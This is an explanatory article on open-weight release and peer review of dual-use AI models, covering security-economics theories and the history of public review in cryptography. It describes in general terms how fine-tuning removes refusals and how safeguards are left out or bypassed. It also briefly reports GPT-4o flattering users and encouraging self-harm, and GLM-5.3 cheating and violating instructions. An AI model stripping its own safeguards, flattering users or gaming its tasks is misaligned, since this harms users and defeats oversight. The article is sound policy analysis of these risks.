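# Open release and peer review of AI models with dual-use capabilities

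## What open release and peer review mean for AI models

Open release means publishing a trained AI model so that anyone can download, run and change it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all released models this way. Many other models, including most of the strongest, run only on computers that their developers control, and outsiders use them through an app or a paid service. The choice matters more as models gain abilities that can be used for both protection and harm. Supporters of open release argue that public scrutiny makes a model safer, much as years of public attack have given cryptographers confidence in the ciphers that protect banking and private messages. Critics answer that publication gives the same abilities to people who intend harm, and that nobody can take them back.

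### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A large AI model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the calculation on many examples and adjusts the numbers to improve the output. The final numbers are called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and the much shorter code that describes the calculation has a working copy of the model. Copying these files costs almost nothing. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

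Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, which are a list of billions of numbers. Ordinary program code is easier to review because programmers write it for other programmers to read, and a careful reader can sometimes spot an error. To inspect weights, reviewers have to experiment by running the model, tracing its internal calculations, and altering it to see what changes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of new examples. It can adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. It can also add harmful abilities or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

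Safeguards are the measures by which developers try to stop misuse. Trained refusals are one such safeguard, and they are part of the model's weights. Others operate outside the model: filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring of accounts, and bans on abusive users. These outside safeguards survive a download only if the new owner wants them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever runs the model can leave the filters out. Refusals remain in the weights after a download, but they are easy to remove. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, judged that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes are enough to undo the existing methods of making a model resist tampering. Even harmless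 fine-tuning can weaken refusals unintentionally. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous ability to unlock.

### The range of access

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides it into six levels, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. The version below adds vetted access and shows what outsiders can examine and what the developer can still control at each level.

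| Form of access | What an outsider can inspect | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Whatever the developer publishes or shows to invited testers | Monitor use, retrain the model, shut it down |
| Restricted access for vetted users | Answers to the users' own requests, on agreed terms | Check identities, log requests, change the model, end a user's access |
| Public app or paid service | Answers to almost any request, but no internal calculations | Monitor and filter requests, ban accounts, replace the model for everyone |
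| Paid service that includes fine-tuning | Answers, and how further training changes them | All of the above, and screen the training examples |
| Downloadable weights | The weights, the internal calculations, and behaviour after any alteration | Publish a new version and ask people to adopt it |
| Weights with training data and code | All of that, and how the model came to be as it is | The same |

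A closed model is one in the first four rows. Under internal use, a company's own staff may rely heavily on a model before any customer sees it. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI monitors most internal and external use of its models, including all internal use in which a model operates tools. Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example of restricted access. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders of computer systems before attackers had anything comparable, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

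The sharpest change comes at the fifth row. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws the line there because developers can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or switch the system off on copies that others hold. With the weights, outsiders can study how a model behaves after someone has tampered with it, which they cannot do by only sending it requests. Some research on how models work internally also requires the weights.

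Companies have only partial control over closed models. Carefully worded requests can get around the safeguards of hosted models too. Fine-tuning services have let customers override refusals, and a company that sees every request may still have little idea what a customer does with the answers.

Developers can also move along the scale in steps and test between them, which is called staged release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes how Z.ai gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights last. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that two weeks passed between the model's announcement and the publication of its weights. Staging gives developers time to find problems while they can still correct them, but that time ends when the weights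 are published.

### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable AI models are not open source, though news reports often call them that. In software, the term means that anyone may use, study, modify and share a program, and that they receive the source code, the form in which a programmer would want to change it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has applied these four freedoms to AI. Its AI definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

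The data requirement in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is a compromise. A developer who cannot lawfully share some of the data may instead describe where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. In its explanation of the definition, the Open Source Initiative says that this makes full reproduction possible without requiring it.

Meta's Llama models, like a typical release, are only partly open. Meta published the weights and the code for running them, but withheld the training code and restricted use through the licence. A reviewer with only the weights can establish that a model gives dangerous advice on some subject, but will struggle to learn whether the data, the filtering or a later round of training caused it, and cannot rebuild the model to check. Someone who wants to misuse the model hardly needs the missing parts, because the weights are enough to run and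 fine-tune it. Partial openness therefore limits reviewers more than attackers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues more generally that the benefits and risks of a release depend on which components the developer publishes.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone at once, because all users reached the model through the company's own computers. A few months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could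 have published a better version, but people could have kept using the copies they already had.

Removing a model from a website slows its spread, since casual users may not look elsewhere, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has saved or reposted. Licence terms do not solve this problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. People also often drop the restrictions when they alter a model and upload it under a new name.

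A developer can keep a model closed and still release it later, but publishing the weights is permanent and has to be decided on what is understood about the model's abilities at the time. Theft of a closed model's weights would be just as permanent.

### Dual-use capabilities

A capability is dual-use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. In cybersecurity, the standard example is finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an intruder do things its makers never intended. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find a vulnerability, but defenders then repair it and attackers exploit it. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also describe it as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own.

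In biology, advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps failing would help both a team growing a virus to develop a vaccine and someone growing one as a weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that AI may speed up the search for medical countermeasures. They also note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

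A developer cannot simply remove a model's harmful abilities and keep the useful ones. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive security work.

Three terms recur in arguments about how much harm a release might do. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The open-closed gap is how many months the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones; Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year in February 2026. When the gap is short, defenders with early access to a closed model have little time to prepare before anyone can download a similar model.

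### Three meanings of peer review

Advocates of openness often say that it exposes models to peer review. "Peer review" here covers three activities that differ in who does the reviewing, what they review, and when.

In journal review, specialists judge whether a paper's methods support its claims, but they do not ordinarily test the model themselves. The study by Casper and colleagues went through this process, as did DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which Tse and colleagues cite as good practice in documentation. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, almost eight months after DeepSeek had released the weights. Referees could ask for changes to the text, but the model was already in circulation.

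In third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the developer tests the model. Outside evaluators can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside groups that will work on the company's premises to examine its models' behaviour, its safeguards and its monitoring. The published protocols cover the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Evaluators don't need the developer's permission to test a model with downloadable weights. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI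 model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 after its release and found that the model sometimes violated its instructions.

Public scrutiny is unplanned review. Users, students, hobbyists, journalists and criminals experiment with a model, and some of them publish what they notice. Far more people can examine a model this way than under contract. But no one has a duty to examine any particular part, and those with bad intent will keep their findings to themselves. They may also use an open model to discover weaknesses in similar closed ones.

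### From scrutiny to safety

None of these activities makes a model safer by itself. The argument that openness improves safety depends on all four of these steps happening: outsiders look at the model, they find flaws, someone fixes them, and the fixes reach the copies in use.

Open release allows people to examine a model but does not guarantee that anyone will. Studying the largest models takes expensive hardware (Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3) and people with the skill and time to do it.

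Finding a flaw requires some agreement on what counts as one. Cryptographers have a strict definition. A cipher's designers state how much computation an attack should require, and any attack that requires less counts as a break, even if it is still impractical. A verification standard is an agreed statement of what is claimed, how to test it and what counts as failure. AI has few such standards. A developer may say that a model is safe to release without specifying which attacker, with what budget, should fail at which task. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but cannot show that it is safe.

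Software security has a settled custom for fixing flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the people who can repair the flaw before anyone else, and publishes after an agreed delay. This custom assumes that a repair exists. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but a developer who learns that fine-tuning removes a model's refusals may have no fix to offer, because fine-tuning with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards.

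The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model depends on everyone who runs a copy or has built a product on it to switch to the fixed version. People harmed by the flaw have a reason to switch, such as a company whose assistant leaks customer data. But when the flaw is a weak safeguard, the copies that most need the fix belong to people misusing the model, who will keep the old version.

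## Theoretical models of when publication helps security

Long before anyone published the weights of a powerful AI model, computer security researchers debated whether publishing a program's source code, or the details of a flaw in it, helps the people who repair flaws more than the people who exploit them. Several built theoretical models with explicit assumptions, so readers can check which assumptions also hold for AI.

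Source code and flaw reports give information about a system that someone may want to attack. Model weights do too, since people attack chatbots, but the weights of a model with dual-use capabilities are also a working tool for attacking other things. The older theory therefore applies directly to attacks on an AI model but needs adapting for attacks that use one.

### Anderson's equivalence result

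Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that in an ideal world openness makes no difference to security in the long run. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts from how testing improves software. Testers find the obvious bugs first. One bug might cause a failure every ten minutes on average, another every 42 minutes, a third once in a thousand hours. After a million hours of testing and repair, most of the bugs that show up more often than that have gone, and the average wait for the next failure has grown roughly in step with the testing. As a formula:

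E ≈ K / t

Here t is the amount of testing so far, E is the chance that the next test causes a failure, and K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. E falls only in proportion to 1/t because some bugs are far harder to find than others, so halving E requires doubling the total testing. If all bugs were equally hard to find, E would fall exponentially.

Suppose hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Defenders who test for t hours then find only as many bugs as they would have found in t/λ hours with the code, so the system would fail at the rate λK/t for anyone who had the code. But attackers don't have the code either, so they search λ times more slowly, which brings the rate back to K/t, the same as for an open system. In Anderson's example, bugs become seven times harder to find. Testers need over an hour to find a bug that would otherwise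 take ten minutes, but 10,000 hours of testing still produces software that runs for about 10,000 hours between failures.

Secrecy does help if only the defenders can see the code, because it then slows only the attackers and the rate drops to K/λt. Anderson expected this advantage to fade in commercial software, because a few dozen employees test with the code, but tens of thousands of customers then test without it, and their effort soon outweighs the employees' even if λ is 100. The developer of a closed AI model has the same kind of advantage, since its staff can examine the weights while outsiders can only send requests.

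The result depends on strong assumptions: there are enough bugs for averages to be meaningful, everyone uses the same definition of a bug throughout, and testers choose their tests at random. It also assumes that each bug is removed as soon as someone finds it, that repairs introduce no new bugs, and that openness changes the difficulty of finding bugs by the same factor for attackers and defenders. AI models fit several of these assumptions badly. Developers have no agreed definition of failure, and a model retrained to refuse one dangerous request may still comply with a reworded version.

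Anderson added this qualification to the title of a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, and he found the departures from the ideal more interesting. Some favour secrecy, at least for a while. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can check whether it works on Linux by searching the source code, but checking Windows requires building test cases first. Other departures favour publication, because vendors often keep quiet about flaws until someone forces them to act. One company spent a nine-month grace period arguing internally over which department was to blame.

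Another departure favours attackers whether the system is open or closed. Suppose a system has a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them after about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand, so the chance that the defender has removed the attacker's bug is only one in a thousand. A language model accepts an almost unlimited variety of requests, so it may well have a very large number of weaknesses that each appear rarely.

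### Swire's two variables

Anderson assumed that openness changes the difficulty equally for attackers and defenders. Peter Swire, an American law professor, let the effects on each side vary separately in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He wanted to explain why programmers say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". His model classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, which gives four cases.

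| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the facts are already easy to find | Open source: publish, so that others can improve the defence |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep the information secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |

Whether secrecy works depends largely on how often attackers can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft by Swire, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but is much less useful against the second if the first survived to tell people where it was. Attacks on firewalls, mass-market software and encryption take few resources, can be repeated endlessly and are easy to describe to others, so hidden traps in these systems do not stay hidden for long. Cryptographers therefore assume that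 the enemy knows everything about a cipher except the key.

The safeguards of a hosted AI model face the same sort of attack, from many people who share what they learn. Its developer can change the filters between attacks, a remedy Swire describes as filling in old pits and digging new ones. But someone who has downloaded the weights can practise unobserved on a target that never changes.

If the weights of a strong dual-use model greatly help both attackers and defenders, Swire's table puts them under information sharing, which in AI means restricted access. But Swire also found that disclosure does more good when the defenders are numerous outsiders, cannot be reached without also informing the attackers, and cannot be ordered to act. The volunteers and small organisations that maintain much of the world's software fit this description, which weakens the case for giving access only to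 a chosen few.

Adam Shostack, a security specialist, noted in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and Swire agreed that it often is. A defender who guesses too low will rely on secrets that attackers have already worked out.

### Rescorla's doubt about finding flaws

Publishing flaws makes most sense if finding and fixing them leaves fewer for attackers. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented at a workshop in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005. He imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor issues a patch, which also tells every attacker that the flaw exists. Many users patch late, and the attacks on them cost C_pub. If she says nothing, no harm follows unless an attacker finds the same flaw, with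 probability p. The attacker then exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase begins anyway. Reporting reduces the expected cost only if:

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, for example, p has to exceed 91% before reporting is worthwhile. The programmer Ben Laurie objected on a mailing list that attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is fixed. Rescorla (2004) answered that a flaw known only to its well-meaning finder causes no break-ins.

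To estimate p, Rescorla looked at whether discoveries slow down as software ages, as they should if people are using up the supply of flaws. He found no statistically reliable slowdown in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. His most generous estimate was that half of all flaws would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years. With that many left, two people would be unlikely to find the same flaw.

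Better data weakened that conclusion. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) used cleaner records from the OpenBSD operating system, which suggested that the supply of vulnerabilities was shrinking. His later work with Stuart Schechter also found a decline, though it was slower and began later. Ozment also found from Microsoft's patch announcements that separate people often discovered the same flaw within a fairly short time, which could not happen regularly if p were close to zero.

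The speed of patching matters as much as p. In the example above, if automatic updates reduced the harm from public attacks to that from secret ones, the threshold for p would fall from 91% to 50%. AI probably raises p, because two people running the same flaw-finding model on the same program will tend to find the same flaws. If so, the case for reporting and fixing flaws is stronger than it was in 2004, and slow patching is more harmful.

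### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest versions of GPT-2, a text-writing model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides of the debate borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asked whether lessons about software flaws carry over to AI research.

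In this framework, a publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to have produced it. The form of publication also matters, because a paper without code or a trained model is of little use to attackers or defenders with few skills.

The benefit to defenders depends on similar questions and on three more: how many extra people will start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to distribute. For software flaws, all of these factors favor publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them less.

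Shevlane and Dafoe chose their contrasting cases from fields where defenders have no easy fix. Research on how to make a dangerous virus does little to help defenders if nobody can develop a vaccine, and there is still none for HIV. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publication made the flaw widely known, but few building owners were going to replace their locks.

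"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" concludes that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security, mainly because fixes are harder to make and to spread. For example, GPT-2 can produce convincing fake text, and no software update can stop people from being deceived by it. A model that finds software flaws is closer to the computer security case, since programmers can fix each flaw it finds. But publishing such a model differs from publishing a single flaw because it gives everyone the means to find an unknown number of flaws at once, in programs whose maintainers have had no warning.

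### The marginal-risk framework

Attackers who can already do something gain little from a new way of doing it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases a six-step procedure on this point. The steps appear below as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists them, with an invented example in which criminals use an open-weight model to break into hospital computers.

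1. **Specify the threat.** Who attacks whom, by what method and with what resources? Here it is a small group without expert hackers that hopes to find flaws in hospital booking software.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** How often do such groups succeed without open-weight models, using ordinary hacking tools, hired specialists or closed models?
3. **Establish the existing defences.** What already stops them, such as software updates, backups and police work?
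4. **Give evidence of the marginal risk.** How much more can the group do with the published weights? A trial might compare similar teams with and without the model.
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** Could the software's makers use the same model to find and fix the flaws first?
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The trial may have used students, for instance, whereas the real attackers are professionals.

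When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to published work on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to say how much risk open-weight models add. They also found that some disagreements came from people addressing different steps of the framework. For example, a study may show that a model can give dangerous information, while its critics address the risk that existed before the model by replying that the same information is in a library.

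Bengio and colleagues object in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increments can add up over successive releases. If each of ten models makes attackers 5% more effective than the one before, every release looks minor compared with its predecessor, but together they make attackers 63% more effective. Shevlane and Dafoe had already warned against excusing a publication because it adds only a little, or because someone else would soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

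One reply is that the framework does not require a comparison with the latest release. An assessor can instead compare each new model with the tools available at a fixed date, so that step four includes the accumulated risk. However, this attributes some risk to the newest developer that would exist even if that developer published nothing. The two comparisons suit different decisions. A developer deciding on a single release needs to know what that release will change, while a government writing rules for all developers needs to know the cumulative effect of the whole series.

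### A welfare model of delay

Withholding a model gains time, but it may delay the wrong people. Commey (2026) examines this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* with a mathematical model of three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get a substitute by theft, by training on a hosted model's answers, or from a foreign developer. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to download. Defenders are scattered, and many have few other ways to get such a model.

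Commey considers a laboratory choosing between four policies for a dual-use model: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over time, with later years counting for less. Policies that publish weights carry a one-off penalty because nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards discourage opportunistic attackers and slightly hinder defenders, but sophisticated adversaries remove them.

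Under restriction, each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. With Commey's illustrative starting values, sophisticated adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43 years. What a release adds to a group's expected capability at a given date is then:

q × e^(−rt)

In this expression, q is how useful the model is to the group, r is the rate at which the group finds substitutes (one divided by its average wait), and t is the time in years. If the model is equally useful to both groups, the benefit added by a release at one year is 39% of that usefulness for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders, because a larger share of adversaries would have had a substitute by then without it.

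This leads to Commey's main result, that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. That alone does not justify releasing the model, because opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes and would gain almost its full value. Sophisticated adversaries may also have more use for the model than defenders do. If they find substitutes four times as fast but get five times as much from the model, a release can still help them more than it helps defenders.

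When harm rises in direct proportion to capability, Commey's model can have a threshold speed of substitution above which open release is better than controlled access. If opportunistic misuse or the disadvantage of irreversibility is great enough, there is no such threshold, and controlled access is better however fast adversaries catch up.

Early access for defenders helps only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of managing this is:

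m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

Here m is the rate at which defenders deploy protections, s is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and w is the length of the window in years. Suppose defenders take two years on average to deploy and adversaries take three months to find a substitute. A one-year window then works only 11% of the time, and making it permanent would barely raise that figure. The benefit depends on how quickly defenders act compared with adversaries, so even a long window can be nearly useless.

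Commey also computed which of the four policies scores best in a fuller version of the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, then repeated the calculation with wider ranges for every input.

| Policy | Score at the starting values | Best in this share of combinations | Same, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Selected defenders first, then release | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
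| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

These shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access does far better when the ranges are wide. The amount of opportunistic misuse had a large effect. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38% of those in the highest quarter. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries catch up had a smaller effect, although it dominates many public arguments about withholding.

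### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has a model that finds software flaws, and a rival will publish an equally capable model in five months whatever the laboratory does. Attackers who have such a model do harm worth H each month until defenders have patched the flaws it can find. General access also brings a defensive benefit, separate from the patching, worth B each month. For example, small organisations can use the model to check their own systems. Patching takes P months from the day defenders first get the model.

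If the laboratory publishes the weights at once, attackers have P months in which to do harm. If it withholds the model from everyone, the same P months begin when the rival publishes. The harm comes later but is no smaller, and the public has lost five months of benefit. Delay achieves something only if defenders use it. Suppose, then, that the laboratory gives the model to selected defenders immediately and that they can do all of the patching. Compared with publishing at once, this gains:

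H × (P or 5, whichever is smaller) − 5 × B

| Case | Monthly harm (H) | Monthly benefit (B) | Months to patch (P) | Gain from defenders first | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6m | $2m | 4 | +$14m | Defenders first |
| Less harm | $2m | $2m | 4 | −$2m | Publish at once |
| More benefit | $6m | $6m | 4 | −$6m | Publish at once |
| Faster patching | $6m | $2m | 1 | −$4m | Publish at once |
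| Slower patching | $6m | $2m | 10 | +$20m | Defenders first |

Fast patching favours immediate release because it leaves attackers little time to exploit anything. Slow patching makes the early start worth more but leaves five months of exposure after the rival publishes. In the starting case, the laboratory would do even better by publishing in month four, as soon as the patches are in place, for a gain of $16 million.

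The result also depends on which defenders the laboratory selects. In the starting case, if the chosen defenders look after only 40% of the exposed systems, they prevent $9.6 million of harm while the public forgoes $10 million of benefit, so early access is no longer worthwhile. If no patch is possible, as with some biological threats, the harm continues for as long as attackers have the model. Withholding the model from everyone then avoids five months of harm and gains $20 million.

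### What needs measuring

None of these models can determine whether a laboratory should publish a particular set of weights, because the answer depends on the values put into them. Rescorla and Ozment disagreed about the value of finding flaws largely because they had different records of when people found them.

Researchers have measured some of the quantities in these models for ordinary software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population after finders disclosed a flaw in full than after limited disclosure. This is evidence of the harm from openness. Measuring the benefit would require counting the defenders who repaired their systems sooner because of what they had read.

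Commey lists what a release review for open-weight models would have to estimate, including how long each group would take to find a substitute, how much the release would add to that group's capabilities, how quickly selected defenders deploy protections and how many systems they cover. The misuse that safeguards deter and the legitimate work they obstruct need to be measured separately. Download counts do not measure any of this, since a user adds protection only by using the model defensively.

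The hardest quantity to estimate is the harm from a rare disaster, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. It can't be estimated from records of past incidents, and Commey treats it as an input. Two people could agree on the speed of patching, the lead over rivals and the monthly harm, and still choose different policies because one expects such a disaster to be more likely or more harmful.

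## The historical record of public review in cryptography

For about fifty years, cryptographers have published designs for strangers to attack, giving them the longest record of what public review can do for security. The principle behind the practice is older. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught in Paris, listed six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it. Only the key, a short value that the correspondents could change at will, had to stay secret. Thousands of soldiers handle a cipher system, so the enemy eventually captures a copy, but an army can replace a key quickly. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also assumed that the enemy knows the system.

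Neither man concluded that designers should publish their ciphers. A designer can assume that a cipher will leak and still try to keep it secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, worked that way for decades, sometimes with good results. It designed the Skipjack cipher in secret. After the government published Skipjack in 1998, academics soon found an attack on 31 of its 32 steps, but none on the whole cipher.

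Outsiders cannot tell a strong secret cipher from a weak one. Police and emergency services in many countries use a radio standard called TETRA, and the European standards body ETSI kept its ciphers secret from the 1990s. In 2023, researchers at a Dutch firm, Midnight Blue, extracted them from a radio. They found that one cipher shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves about four billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to search.

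### DES and its 56-bit key

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, was the first cipher that large numbers of outsiders examined. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed NIST, had asked for proposals in 1973, and IBM supplied the design. The Bureau published the complete algorithm but not the reasons behind eight small substitution tables, the S-boxes, on which much of the cipher's strength depends. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables.

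They also objected that the key was too short. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford estimated that a machine costing $20 million could try them all in about a day. At a workshop in 1976, Diffie proposed a change that would allow a longer key. Representatives of Collins Radio and Motorola replied that DES was already close to the limit of what would fit on a chip. They added that a longer key might delay manufacture by a year or two, and the Bureau kept the key at 56 bits.

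IBM and the NSA both denied that the agency had interfered in the design of DES. Walter Tuchman, who led the work at IBM, told an interviewer in 1978 that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire", and the agency's director, Bobby Inman, called the accusation totally false in a speech the next year. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, compared these statements with an internal NSA history, which the agency partly released in 2008 and 2013 after a campaign of declassification requests. According to that history, the NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on the design jointly. The agency helped strengthen the S-boxes, but it also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to search than it would have been with a 64-bit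 key.

The suspicion about the S-boxes turned out to be wrong. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how small differences between two messages spread through a cipher. It worked less well on DES than on many variants of it. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then revealed that the team had known the method in the 1970s and designed DES to resist it.

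Outsiders had therefore spent years worrying about the part of the cipher whose rationale was secret. They had been right from the beginning that the key, whose length was public, was too short, but this had little effect. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, and NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2005. Bernstein argues that officials delayed stronger ciphers by decades by repeatedly denying that DES was exploitable.

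### The attempt to review papers before publication

During the dispute over DES, the NSA was also worried about academic papers. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that researchers who presented cryptographic work at an international meeting might be breaking arms export law. Meyer said he was writing as a private citizen. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman delivered his students' papers himself at the next conference. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and lifted it after protests.

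Inman wanted a more orderly arrangement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group in 1980, and the following year the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publishing. The agency could ask for changes or deletions, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would damage research that civilians needed to protect their own data.

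Some authors sent their papers to the NSA, which seldom objected. The agency had no power over those who did not take part, and the practice faded during the 1980s as academic cryptography grew. In 1989, after seeing a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox on two ciphers he had designed, Khufu and Khafre, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, but someone who had a copy passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet. Biham and Shamir published an attack on a 16-round version of Khafre in 1991.

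It is hard to judge whether the voluntary scheme prevented any harm, because a successful objection would have left no public record. The field still developed in the open, and by the 1990s the US government was relying on it to help replace DES.

### How the AES competition worked

In January 1997 NIST announced a public contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish a complete specification, explain their design choices, report the attacks they knew of and give up royalties if they won. Every cipher had to encrypt 128-bit blocks and accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits.

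Those key lengths also set the standard for a break, which was any method noticeably faster than trying every key (up to 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 128-bit key). Entrants, judges and attackers all used this standard from the start, and attackers did not have to show that a break would harm anyone.

| Date | Ciphers remaining | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 15 | Entries close; the first round of public attack follows |
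| August 1999 | 5 | NIST names the finalists |
| October 2000 | 1 | NIST chooses Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers |
| November 2001 | 1 | NIST publishes the standard |

The entrants, who had a strong incentive to find faults in each other's work, did much of the attacking. Within a year, they and others had publicly broken five of the fifteen ciphers.

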